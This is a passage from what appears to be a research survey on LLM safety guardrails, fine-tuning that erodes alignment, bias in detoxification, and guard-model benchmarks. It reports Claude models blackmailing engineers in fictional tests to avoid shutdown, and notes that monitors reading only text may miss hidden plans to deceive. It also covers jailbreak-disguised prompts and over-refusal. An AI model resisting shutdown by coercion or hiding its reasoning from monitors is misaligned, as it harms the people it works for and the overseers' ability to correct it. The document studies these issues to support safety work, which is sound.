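These figures count all answers to harmful prompts, including harmless ones. In a sample of 40 answers from the unguarded model, 34 were harmful. The model is a base version of Qwen2.5, not the version its developer trained for chat, which helps explain why it answered 73% of the harmful prompts. Jev would have fewer harmful answers to prevent if the model were better aligned.

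### How the model limits the guard

A guardrail cannot prevent more harmful replies than the model would have produced, and that limit varies among the four models in *GR-SAP*. The table gives each model's average percentage of harmful replies on four sets of safety prompts. The last two columns give the results after fine-tuning on harmless tasks such as mathematics and medical questions, the first using the task data alone and the second using training data that included 10% safety examples.

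| Model | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on task data | Fine-tuned with safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3 | 3.7% | 6.3% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 12.4% | 16.4% | 10.7% |
| Mistral | 37.3% | 45.5% | 13.7% |

Before either model is fine-tuned, a guard with 80% recall would prevent about 30 harmful replies from Mistral per 100 of these prompts, but only about one from OLMo 2 per 200. It would wrongly block a similar share of harmless replies from either model, as in the earlier base-rate example.

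Measurement error is also a problem for the safest models. WildGuard scored all the replies, and if it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones, those false positives could account for OLMo 2's entire 0.6%. Using WildGuard as the guardrail too would mean that the same classifier both filtered the replies and scored them. An experiment on a well-aligned model therefore needs either human judges or a separate classifier with very few false positives, and many more prompts than the usual few hundred. If only 0.6% of replies are harmful, 500 prompts would produce about three harmful replies, which is too few to show whether a guardrail helped.

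The limit also depends on the choice of prompts. In the WildGuard experiment, the unguarded models gave harmful replies to between 39% and 60% of the disguised requests. An operator whose users mostly ask ordinary questions should expect a much smaller benefit than such a test suggests.

### How fine-tuning erodes alignment

In *GR-SAP*, all four models gave harmful replies more often after fine-tuning on harmless task data. Llama 3's rate of harmful replies to one set of jailbreak prompts rose from 10.5% to 21.5% within 3,000 steps of training on school mathematics problems.

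Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, studied the same problem from the start of alignment. (Their title uses "guardrails" to mean safety learned in training, not an external system.) They trained a Llama 2 base model with seven billion parameters to follow instructions, and it gave harmful replies to 63.3% of test prompts. Adding about 7,700 safety examples to the training cut that to 3.3%.

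They then fine-tuned the safer model on one of two harmless datasets. Harmful replies rose to 32.3% after training on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, and to 29.7% after training on SAMSum, which teaches a model to summarise chat conversations. Either dataset undid nearly half of the improvement from safety training. Models trained without the safety examples gave harmful replies about 55% of the time after the same fine-tuning, so some protection remained.

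Hsiung and colleagues suspected that safety training weakens faster when its examples resemble the later task. To test this, they measured similarity from the model's internal activations, then trained separate models on the 5,000 safety examples most like the task data and the 5,000 least like it. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, 44.7% of replies were harmful with the most similar examples and 39.7% with the least similar. After fine-tuning on SAMSum, the figures were 39.0% and 35.7%. Differences this small could be due to chance in a test of a few hundred prompts, although the gap reached 10.3 points in one test of a larger model. Choosing dissimilar examples may help a little, but it doesn't prevent most of the loss in safety.

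#### Preserving safety during fine-tuning

Adding safety examples to the new training data worked better, although the benefit depended on the task. When safety examples made up 3% of the data, harmful replies after SAMSum training fell from 29.7% to 2.7%, slightly below the 3.3% measured before fine-tuning. After Alpaca training, they fell only from 32.3% to 21.7%.

Another method in the study, Backdoor Enhanced Alignment, trains the model to associate a secret phrase with safe replies, and the operator then adds that phrase to prompts when the model is in use. It reduced harmful replies to 2.0% after SAMSum training and 3.7% after Alpaca training, with safety examples making up only 1% of the data. Because the method changes the weights and adds text to each prompt, it is partly alignment training and partly a guardrail.

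The quality of the safety examples matters a great deal. The *GR-SAP* method has each model write its own safety questions and answers, because developers rarely publish their alignment data. A guard model then finds the unsafe answers. After fine-tuning, 5.0% of Llama 3's replies were harmful when these answers were deleted, compared with 0.6% when they were replaced with safer ones. A guard model can therefore help preserve trained safety without running in the finished product.

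Adding publicly available safety data sometimes increased harmful replies. Examples from the BeaverTails dataset raised Llama 3's rate of harmful replies from 6.3% to 31.6%. Hsiung and colleagues had used prompts from the same dataset successfully, but they paired them with answers from an aligned Llama 2 chatbot. More safety data isn't always better either. When *GR-SAP* raised the share of safety data from 10% to 30% during training on mathematics problems, Llama 3's harmful replies to jailbreak prompts rose from 0.9% to 8.1%.

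Safety examples usually do little harm to performance on the new task. Most accuracy scores in the *GR-SAP* experiments changed by less than one percentage point, but Mistral lost about nine points on a test of identifying what pronouns refer to and four on medical questions.

### Whether guard models recover the loss

A separate guard model still works after fine-tuning, but it may not catch everything the chatbot has stopped refusing. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, tested this with agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running code or using tools such as a web browser. They fine-tuned several models on harmless examples of such tasks.

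Fine-tuning made the agents more capable and usually less safe. After training on web tasks, Llama 3.1 8B completed 22.4% of ordinary tasks, up from 2.4%, and 61.9% of harmful ones, up from 23.8%. Some of the extra harm must come from greater skill, since an agent that can barely use a website can't complete many harmful tasks on it. The fall in refusals of harmful tasks, from 31.8% to 7.9%, is better evidence that the model's alignment had weakened. Two other models, GLM-4 and Qwen2.5, completed more harmful web tasks after training even though they refused slightly more of them, which suggests that greater skill was the main cause for those models.

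The researchers tested guard models and their own guardrail, PING, on harmful coding tasks. PING starts each of the agent's replies with a phrase chosen to encourage refusals of harmful tasks but not harmless ones. They found the phrase by having a language model propose candidates and keeping the one that worked best. They could not edit the start of Gemini's replies, so they added the phrase to the end of the user's prompt. The table gives the percentage of harmful coding tasks refused.

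| Agent | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 15.2% | 19.9% |
| After fine-tuning | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| With Llama Guard 3 | 12.2% | 11.8% |
| With WildGuard | 12.2% | 26.9% |
| With PING | 35.6% | 69.5% |
| With PING and Llama Guard 3 | 38.8% | 71.8% |
| With PING and WildGuard | 39.1% | 80.8% |

Both guards recovered about three-quarters of the refusals that Llama had lost. For Gemini, Llama Guard 3 recovered about half, and WildGuard more than made up the loss. But neither agent refused many harmful tasks to begin with, and even the better guard let through 73% of Gemini's. Llama Guard and WildGuard are built to judge conversations, so they may not recognise danger in a routine-looking instruction to delete a file. They could well do better with hate speech or insults, which Hahm and colleagues didn't test.

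The combined results also show that a guard's recall doesn't always fall as the system behind it gets safer. WildGuard caught about 10% of the harmful tasks that the fine-tuned Llama agent would not have refused, but only about 5% of those that remained once PING was in place. For Gemini, the figure rose from about 25% to 37%. WildGuard and PING therefore tended to miss the same tasks with Llama but not with Gemini, so an operator can't predict how much a second layer will add from how well it works alone.

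WildGuard added only a few refusals of harmful tasks, but it had no measurable effect on either agent's success at ordinary coding tasks. PING reduced Llama's success rate on ordinary tasks from about 72% to 69%.

### How far alignment training carries over to new situations

An external guardrail is likely to add the most in situations that alignment training didn't prepare the model for. Several experiments from 2026 show that these situations can be hard to predict. The experiments concern behaviour such as deception and blackmail, so they are only indirect evidence about toxicity.

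Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why some of Anthropic's Claude models misbehaved in fictional scenarios, for instance by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chat conversations in which the model had no tools. The researchers concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that this training had not taught the model how to behave as an agent. Adding tools to the training scenarios substantially reduced the misbehaviour, even though the tools did not help with the requests.

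They then compared different training examples by measuring Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour in three kinds of test scenario, which started at 22%. Training on about 10,000 examples in which an AI behaved well in scenarios very similar to the tests reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasons for that behaviour, the rate fell to 3%, and with more examples of this kind it reached about 1%.

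Yet training on near-copies of the test improved the score without reducing misbehaviour in separate automated audits, and it made the test less useful for detecting problems. A dataset in which Claude gives thoughtful advice to users facing their own ethical dilemmas worked better. It matched the best test result with 3 million tokens of training text instead of 85 million, and gave the best overall result in an audit. The quality of the advice was crucial, as misbehaviour stayed at 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's written principles for the model.

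Training on documents can also help. Kutasov and colleagues cut a model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training it on text about those principles and on stories of AIs behaving well, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from adding documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs partway through a model's training. The documents about badly behaved AIs made the model worse in situations close to those they described, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. On more realistic chat and agent tests, the kind of document made little difference.

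Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly. He also warns that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only text may miss more problems. This limitation matters less for detecting toxic language, which a filter can find in the reply, than for detecting a hidden plan to deceive someone.

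Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more positive results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods for ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. However, all ten problems already had public benchmarks, so the agents could measure their progress. A developer can't do this for a failure that nobody has noticed.

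## Experiments on bias and unequal treatment of social groups

A safety method can reduce the number of toxic replies but leave the model as biased as before. The method can also be biased itself, for instance if it blocks more harmless messages from one group than from another. Researchers test for these problems separately. They check whether a method reduces bias by comparing what the model writes about different groups with and without the method, and whether it treats people equally by comparing its mistakes across groups.

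### How detoxification affects minority groups

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) detoxified GPT-2 in four ways: further training on non-toxic comments, steering with PPLM, steering with GeDi, and an output filter that returned the least toxic of ten drafts. They then measured how well the models predicted three sets of harmless tweets. The first set was in African American English, the second had equivalents of those tweets in what they call White-Aligned English, and the third mentioned minority identities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

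Further training and both kinds of steering made GPT-2 worse at predicting all three sets, especially the two minority sets. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on White-Aligned English and 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities. Plain GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English as on White-Aligned English, and that ratio rose to almost 400 as the researchers increased GeDi's strength.

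Perplexity can't measure the output filter's effect, because the filter doesn't change the model's probabilities. The researchers therefore also gave each system the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect and had crowdworkers compare its continuations with plain GPT-2's. All four methods reduced toxicity, but the continuations were consistently worse after African American English prompts. With all four methods, including the filter, the continuations also tended to change the subject. Raters preferred GeDi for staying on topic only half as often after African American English prompts as after White-Aligned English ones. The test is too small to rank the four methods by how unequally they treat the dialects.

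Welbl and colleagues found a similar pattern when they filtered training data. Their standard model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering raised both losses, but the increase was larger for female actors. Among ethnic groups, loss rose most for sentences about Hispanic Americans, even though the standard model had predicted them best. Loss also rose more for tweets in African American English than for White-Aligned tweets, and the standard model already had a higher loss on the African American English tweets (5.53 against 4.77).

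The classifier behind the filter probably explains much of this. Perspective scored 27.9% of the tweets in African American English above 0.5 for toxicity, compared with 15.4% of the White-Aligned ones. The two sets of tweets were not matched for content, so part of the gap could reflect a real difference in toxicity. The pattern in the models' own output is harder to explain by a real difference in toxicity. Of the standard model's continuations that Perspective scored above 0.5, 4.1% contained the word "gay", compared with 30.2% for the model trained on the cleanest data. One of the researchers read 50 continuations and judged about a third to be false positives, a third toxic and a third unclear.

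Human ratings also differed from Perspective's scores in a comparison of dialects. When the standard model continued each tweet 25 times, Perspective classified at least one continuation as toxic for 72% of tweets in African American English and 59% of White-Aligned tweets. The strictest training filter reduced these figures to 22% and 14%. People who rated 100 continuations for each model and dialect found no clear difference between the dialects, with or without the filter. The filter seems to have reduced toxicity for both groups of speakers while making the model worse at African American English.

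#### Why a filter can look fairer than it is

Welbl and colleagues also estimated the effect of an output filter that picks the best of four drafts. It raised the loss by at most 0.09 to 0.13 for every group, so it seems to treat them almost equally. They warn against that conclusion, because loss is a poor way to detect a biased filter. If a filter lets through at least a fraction ε of any kind of text, it can raise the loss per token on a text of n tokens by no more than

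−ln(ε)/n

If a filter rejected all but one in a hundred million of the texts that mention a woman, the loss on a 100-token text would rise by at most 0.18. That is about as much as the strictest training filter raised it on the least toxic web documents, yet users would almost never see a woman mentioned. A small difference in loss therefore doesn't rule out bias, although a large one is good evidence of it. This makes the human ratings from Xu, Pathak and colleagues better evidence about output filters, and they suggest that filters have the same problem as the other methods.

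Xu, Pathak and colleagues blame the labelled comments that all four methods learned from. Crowdworkers who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse, and many toxic comments attack minorities, so classifiers learn to associate the dialect and the names of these groups with toxicity. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, review earlier work in which annotators became significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive once they knew its probable dialect. Better labels should therefore help both guardrails and alignment training.

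### Mistakes by current guard models

Sabadin and colleagues tested three guard models on HateCheck, a set of short test sentences, and its versions in ten other languages. Some sentences are harmless but resemble hate, such as a reply that quotes an insult to object to it. Others express hatred implicitly, without slurs, swearing or open insults. The table gives the percentage of harmless look-alikes that each guard flagged, then the percentage of implicit hate that it missed.

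| Guard model | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41 / 15 | 43 / 50 | 23 / 72 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26 / 9 | 29 / 63 | 20 / 77 |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 61 / 1 | 69 / 16 | 57 / 40 |

PolyGuard missed almost no implicit hate in English, but it flagged most of the harmless sentences that resembled it. The smallest guard flagged about two-thirds of the sentences that quoted or referred to hate in order to oppose it, and 52% of those in which people used a reclaimed slur about themselves or their own group. Guards like these could easily silence people discussing the abuse they receive.

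Larger guards were much better at distinguishing hate from similar but non-hateful text in nine of the languages, but barely better in Arabic and romanised Hindi. In those two languages, the larger Qwen3Guard missed more implicit hate than the small one. PolyGuard's training data included both languages, so adding a language to the training data does not guarantee equal protection.

These guards might do better at the job their developers built them for, which is judging requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy. Sabadin and colleagues instead gave them isolated statements, presented as user messages. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, a company that builds safety-detection systems.

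Small tests can exaggerate differences between groups. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a guard makes mistakes 10% of the time in each of ten languages, a test with 100 sentences per language will show, on average, a gap of 9.2 percentage points between the best and worst languages. With 400 sentences per language, the expected gap is 4.6 points. The differences between English and Hindi in the table are far too large to be explained by chance, but a guard that seems a few points worse for one group may not actually be worse.

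#### Dialects and targets

HateCheck compares languages, not dialects of English. The most direct recent test of guardrails and dialect is *Not Safe for All* (2026), which compares how image generators' safety filters treat prompts in five English dialects. In its tests, one text filter blocked harmless prompts in Chicano English 28 percentage points more often than those in standard English. Typos that altered the prompts by a similar amount did not explain the difference, so the filter seems to react to the dialect and not just to unusual spelling. But prompts in Indian English had gaps near zero. Filters for chatbots may behave differently, but they also have to judge written prompts.

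Guards can also protect some targets of abuse better than others. In *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias*, Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on texts about nine characteristics, including race, gender and disability. Even the best classifiers, which they had fine-tuned for this task, had miss rates about 20 percentage points higher for the worst-protected characteristic than for the best-protected one. The detectors did worst on nationality and physical appearance. Texts that targeted two characteristics at once were even harder to detect. RoBERTa-large's miss rate was up to 44 percentage points higher when a text targeted both gender and sexual orientation than when it targeted only one of them.

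Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, found unequal flag rates in commercial moderation services too.

### Refusals by aligned models

Alignment training can produce the same kind of unequal treatment without a guardrail. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that refuses to write stereotypes about Mexican people but lists some when given the same request about French people.

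Refusals can also depend on the dialect of a prompt, and training aimed at equal treatment may not fully correct this. Counterfactual fairness fine-tuning teaches a model to respond in the same way to two prompts that differ only in what they reveal about a person's group. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that after such training, Llama 3.1 8B refused prompts less often, but its refusal rate for African American English was 5.46%, nearly twice the 2.85% rate for Standard American English.

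Some evidence points in the other direction. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compares Llama 3.1 8B with an "uncensored" version that lacks its safety training. When prompted in African American English, the uncensored model wrote explanations that scored 11% higher on a measure of reading ease, while its accuracy fell by only 1%. The paper suggests that safety training had made the model less likely to simplify its explanations for these users. But this comparison used only prompts in African American English, so the uncensored model might write more simply for everyone.

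### Whether replies become less biased

In 2020, the Facebook team behind BlenderBot tried to reduce the chatbot's gender bias by controlling how often it used gendered words. They labelled each training reply by whether it contained such words, then asked the trained chatbot for replies without them. It used gendered words less often, and a classifier flagged 5.3% of its replies to Reddit contexts as offensive, down from 10.0%. But only about 55% of its replies to hostile testers were acceptable, the same as for the original chatbot.

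Flagged replies probably fell because many insults are gendered words. Hostile testers can still get a chatbot to agree that old people are gross without gendered language. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether the chatbot became fairer to women, because a chatbot can avoid the word "she" and still treat women and men differently.

Preference training had a similarly uneven effect on InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* that it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but it did not improve significantly on two bias tests, Winogender and CrowS-Pairs. CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of nearly identical sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and the researchers measured how evenly the model divided its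 probability between the two. Telling InstructGPT to be respectful made its choices more lopsided, which counts as more bias on this measure. A weakness of the measure is that a model that firmly preferred the less stereotyped sentence would also get a bad score.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) provide the strongest evidence that preference training can hide a bias without removing it. In *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions about People Based on Their Dialect*, they gave language models texts in African American English and Standard American English, without mentioning race, and measured which adjectives the models associated with the speaker. They compared these adjectives with those the models associated with Black people when the prompt named them explicitly.

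Models trained on human feedback associated much more favourable adjectives with Black people when the prompt mentioned race, but their associations with speakers of African American English did not improve in the same way. In hypothetical decisions, the models also matched these speakers with less prestigious jobs and more often chose to convict them of crimes or sentence them to death. Human raters can easily spot and mark down an insult about a racial group, but they are much less likely to notice that a polite job suggestion would have been different if the user had written in another dialect.

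#### Steering and prompting on BBQ

BBQ is a widely used test of whether a model relies on stereotypes to answer questions. Some of its questions leave out the information needed to answer them, so the correct answer is "unknown". For example, the model might read that a man and a woman left a meeting and then have to say which of them is the secretary. In other versions, the text adds the missing information, and the model should use it even if the answer fits a stereotype.

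*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) tests several debiasing methods on BBQ's questions about gender, nationality and religion, using Llama 3.1 and 3.2. Prompts that warned the models against bias improved accuracy on ambiguous questions, where the text doesn't contain the answer, but sharply reduced it on questions where the text does. This resembles over-refusal, because a model that always answered "unknown" would get every ambiguous question right but be useless for the others. The paper's own methods leave the prompt alone and adjust particular neurons to which they trace biased answers. These methods reduced bias on the ambiguous questions with little loss of accuracy on the rest. A guardrail that steers a model can therefore reduce some kinds of bias, at least when the bias appears in a single answer.

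#### Guards and stereotypes

A guard model can only block stereotypes that it detects. Majumdar and colleagues compared Llama Guard 3 with a general-purpose Llama model and with DeBERTa, a much smaller classifier that they fine-tuned to detect bias. They gave the two Llama models ten labelled examples with each text to be classified. The table shows F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for distinguishing biased from unbiased texts.

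| Collection and content | Llama Guard 3 | Llama 3.1 70B | Fine-tuned DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain (hateful posts) | 90 | 92 | 91 |
| ToxiGen (machine-written hate) | 84 | 82 | 83 |
| StereoSet (stereotypes) | 36 | 76 | 77 |
| BBQ (stereotyped answers) | 17 | 74 | 95 |
| WinoBias, first part (gender and jobs) | 1 | 42 | 92 |
| BEC-Pro (gender and jobs) | 0 | 92 | 100 |

Llama Guard detected hate as well as the others did, but it missed most stereotypes and almost all content about gender and jobs. An operator who installs it to prevent bias will therefore mostly get protection against open hatred.

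DeBERTa's scores show that a classifier can learn to recognise these texts, but they probably overstate how well it would work in a product, because DeBERTa had trained on other examples from the same collections. The researchers did remove near-duplicates from the test. Across all the collections, the large Llama model wrongly flagged 56% of the unbiased texts, compared with 19% for Llama Guard and 23% for DeBERTa. It isn't obvious that a guardrail should block the job-related sentences, since most would be unremarkable in a single reply.

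Conversations give subtler bias more chances to appear. *DyMT-ESB* (Hida, Kaneko et al., 2026) used GPT-4o mini to chat with six models about topics related to 240 stereotypes. GPT-4o mini adapted each message to the model's previous reply and avoided stating the stereotype. It also judged whether the replies supported the stereotype, and its judgments agreed moderately well with those of three researchers on the team. Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one biased reply in 19% of five-turn conversations, compared with 4% when it was asked about a stereotype once. Five independent replies, each with a 4% chance of being biased, would produce about the same result, so the longer conversations don't show that Llama's individual replies became more biased.

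The researchers then applied ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, to the finished conversations. It checked each user message and reply, and a single flag ended the conversation. In an older test with scripted and often openly stereotyped messages, ShieldGemma had stopped most conversations by the fifth turn. It stopped fewer of the new conversations, and biased replies remained in those it let through.

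ShieldGemma may be an unusually weak guard for this purpose. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested four guard models on a mixture of safety collections, and ShieldGemma missed 50% of the harmful items, more than any of the others, though it also raised the fewest false alarms. The result from Hida and colleagues is good evidence that a guard can miss polite bias, but another guard might catch more of it.

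### Differences that appear only across many replies

No published experiment seems to show a guard model or output filter reducing differences between groups that appear only across many replies. As the career-advice example showed, a guard or filter would need outside information about the model's overall behaviour to do this. Most of the guard-model tests above measure whether the guard can recognise bias in a single text, which is easier.

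Researchers comparing groups can also easily mistake random variation for bias. *Compared to What?* (2026) describes a test on 919 medical cases in which swapping the patient's gender changed about 15% of a model's answers. Paraphrasing one sentence of the case changed about as many. Without the paraphrasing test, the researchers could have mistaken the model's general sensitivity to wording for gender bias. To show that a guardrail reduces unequal treatment, researchers need to make a similar comparison with and without the guardrail.

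Training methods have come closer to addressing the problem directly. Khalifa and colleagues used their distributional method to raise the share of women in generated biographies, although it remained below their target of one half. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) proposes a similar goal for conversations. A model should be equally likely to behave in a given way whichever group the prompt mentions, if the rest of the prompt is the same. The paper argues that ordinary reward models and GRPO don't enforce this. GRPO compares several replies to the same prompt, but not replies to prompts that mention different groups. The proposed training objectives add a comparison across groups.

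Among methods that don't change the model's weights, steering seems the most promising. *COFT* (2026) describes a system that replaces words revealing a person's group with a neutral placeholder, runs the model on both versions of the prompt, and uses both runs to restrict which tokens the model can choose. This lets it act on a difference between groups while writing a single reply, which an ordinary filter cannot do. But it works best when the prompt states the group openly, for example with a pronoun or the name of a religion. For less direct clues, such as a name associated with one gender, it needs a separate detector to find the words to replace. Dialect would be even harder, because the clues can be spread throughout the message.

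## Benchmarks that test guardrails as classifiers

Many tests of guardrails are run without a chatbot. Researchers collect prompts or replies, label each one harmful or harmless, and have the guardrail classify them. They compare its classifications with the labels to calculate its recall and false positive rate, and some also record the time and cost of each classification. This method makes it practical to compare dozens of guardrails on the same texts.

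### Specialised guards against general models

Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, compared five guardrails from the market with six general chat models. They gave each general model a short instruction to output 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a benign one. Their benchmark, BELLS, has 330 harmful prompts in 11 categories, 330 benign ones and 330 borderline ones, plus more than 5,000 disguised versions. It combines the results into one score:

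¼·(recall on plain prompts) + ¼·(recall on disguised prompts) + ½·(1 − false positive rate)

GPT-4 came first with 0.926. The best of the five guardrails, NVIDIA's NeMo, scored 0.820, just below the weakest general model. The scoring makes guards that do very little look better than they are. A guard that never flags anything gets 0.5, and LLM Guard scored 0.700 even though it missed almost every plain harmful prompt.

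The gap was also wide on harassment and discrimination. The general models caught 97% to 100% of these prompts. Lakera Guard, a commercial product, caught 50%, and Llama Guard 4, which the researchers tested only on plain prompts, caught 57%. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard caught none. But this category had only 30 prompts, so even a model that caught them all could have a true recall of about 89%.

These results are weaker evidence against specialised guards than they seem. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard mainly detect jailbreaks, so it isn't surprising that they missed plain insults. NeMo caught every harassment prompt, but it did so using GPT-3.5, a general model. GPT-4 may also have had an advantage, because it drafted the labels that people then reviewed.

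*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a larger successor, reached a different conclusion. It tested 33 systems from 17 developers, 24 of them on plain prompts. The researchers used 100 prompts in each of 11 harm categories and 300 benign ones, and two of them approved every prompt. They ran this test five times and reported 95% intervals. The table shows a selection of the systems.

| System | Type | Recall, all harms | False positive rate | Recall, hate speech | Seconds per prompt |
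|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | guard | 94.9% | 0.0% | 85% | 0.19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | general | 93.5% | 0.3% | 75% | 0.72 |
| Ministral 3B | general | 92.9% | 1.7% | 91% | 0.43 |
| WildGuard | guard | 92.5% | 0.3% | 83% | 0.17 |
| Lakera Guard | guard | 89.6% | 20.3% | 83% | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.2 | general | 89.5% | 0.3% | 64% | 1.04 |
| OpenAI moderation | guard | 74.1% | 2.3% | 76% | 0.34 |
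| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | general | 74.0% | 0.0% | 62% | n/a |
| Llama Guard 4 | guard | 70.4% | 2.0% | 42% | 0.29 |
| Azure text filter (one run) | guard | 52.9% | 1.7% | 90% | n/a |
| ShieldGemma 2B | guard | 18.3% | 0.0% | 3% | 0.03 |

The first three systems in the table do not differ significantly in recall, so a specialised guard can match a good general model on this task. The two types also overlap heavily in the rest of the table. On prompts disguised to get past a filter, the typical general model detected more attacks than the typical dedicated detector and raised fewer false alarms. Lakera Guard detected the most attacks of any system, but it also flagged 82% of the harmless prompts.

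The general models' results depend partly on the wording of the instruction they were given. Waibl and colleagues gave them all the same one-line instruction to keep the comparison neutral. In a separate trial, a longer instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy by ten percentage points but lowered GPT-5.2's by four to eight. An operator who tuned the instruction for each model would get a different ranking.

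The origin of the test prompts can also affect scores. In an early run, a small Mistral model scored about 97%, well ahead of the rest, on a test that included prompts written by another Mistral model. The researchers had a third model paraphrase those prompts, and the score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. They suspect that the small model was recognising the other Mistral model's style. A similar problem may remain with Claude Haiku 4.5, which helped select the machine-written prompts. As a classifier, it caught 77% of the harmful prompts in that group but only 58% of those from other sources. This problem resembles circular scoring, except that the close relationship is between the classifier and the test material.

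### Hate speech

Hate speech was the second-hardest category in BELLS-O. The 24 systems caught between 3% and 91% of it, with an average of 73%. The benchmark has no separate figures for harassment.

Overall recall is a poor guide to how well a guard detects hate. Microsoft's Azure filter missed nearly half of all harmful prompts but caught 90% of the hateful ones. Its misses were mostly in other areas, such as cyberattacks, where it caught only 7%. A forum operator who chose GPT-5.2 for its higher overall score would let through far more hate than one who chose Azure. Each hate-speech figure has a margin of error of up to about ten points, so the systems that scored between 83% and 91% can't be ranked, but Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma were clearly much worse.

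The general models also did much worse here than on harassment in BELLS, possibly because of how the prompts are written. Waibl and colleagues describe most of their hate-speech prompts as statements rather than requests. One claims, for example, that wheelchair users are only pretending to be disabled. A model asked whether a "prompt" is harmful may check for a dangerous request and miss an offensive opinion.

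BELLS-O doesn't measure how well guards detect hateful replies. Its second test has 1,300 pairs of prompts and replies, but the researchers left out hate speech because replies to hateful statements tended to agree with them without adding new harmful information. That is a sensible reason to exclude them from a test about dangerous information. When the concern is toxicity, though, the agreement itself is harmful, as when Facebook's chatbot agreed with a tester that old people are gross.

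### False positives, speed and cost

Qwen3Guard flagged none of the 300 benign prompts. Waibl and colleagues point out that this result is compatible with an actual false positive rate of up to 1.3%. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, a guard with a 1.3% false positive rate and 95% recall would raise about 14 false alarms for every harmful message it caught. Ruling out such a rate would require a much larger set of benign prompts.

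The benign prompts were also easy to classify, because the researchers excluded borderline cases. Sabadin and colleagues used harmless English prompts that resemble harmful ones, and the same size of Qwen3Guard had a false positive rate of 26% on them.

The lack of borderline prompts also makes it hard to see the downside of higher recall. Qwen3Guard can label a text safe, controversial or unsafe, and the figures in the table count "controversial" as harmful. If the operator lets controversial prompts through, recall falls from 94.9% to 82.3%. The stricter setting appears to have no downside on this test because there are no borderline prompts for it to block by mistake. In a real service, some borderline prompts would come from people discussing racism or asking about history.

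Lakera Guard had the opposite problem, flagging one in five clearly benign prompts at its default setting, while several guards with higher recall flagged almost none. Changing the settings might lower this rate, but BELLS-O didn't test that.

Specialised guards were typically about five times faster than general models. Part of this gap arose because the researchers ran many of the guards directly on rented graphics cards and didn't count network time for those. Among systems reached over the internet, the specialised guards were still about three times faster on prompts and replies.

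In the latest version of their paper, Waibl and colleagues say that cost depends more on how an operator runs a guard than on the type of guard. Checking a million prompts with Qwen3Guard would cost about $129 on a rented graphics card that handles one prompt at a time, and about $4 on a cheaper card that processes 512 together. The same job would cost about $29 with Ministral, $64 with gpt-oss-120b and $490 with GPT-5.2. An earlier abstract, covering 28 systems, said that specialised guards were about ten times cheaper than general models at content moderation, but the latest version drops that figure.

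CeSIA's *BELLS-O (BELLS Operational)* reports that the project's public leaderboard weights recall, false positives, delay and cost equally. A guard that misses a lot of harm can therefore make up for it by being fast and cheap. Users can change the weights, and anyone choosing a guard for toxicity probably should.

### Specific policies and other languages

These benchmarks use broad categories, while companies enforce particular rules. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built *POLY-GUARD* from more than 150 real policies in eight areas, including social media, human resources and finance. (It is unrelated to the PolyGuard guard models.) They extracted over 1,000 rules and had poorly aligned language models write texts that broke each one. They then had each text rewritten to obey the rule while staying on the same subject. The harmless half is therefore much harder than in BELLS-O.

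None of the 19 guards did well everywhere. Llama Guard 4 caught 55% of violations of the social media messaging policies but only 4% of violations of those based on the EU's AI Act. On Instagram categories, the guards were on average much better at detecting hate speech (an F1 score of 0.715) than people misrepresenting their identity (0.273). Newer versions of a guard aren't always better at detecting familiar harms. Llama Guard's average F1 score across 23 Instagram categories rose from 0.294 in the first version to 0.605 in the fourth, but its score for hate speech fell slightly between the third and fourth versions, from 0.777 to 0.734.

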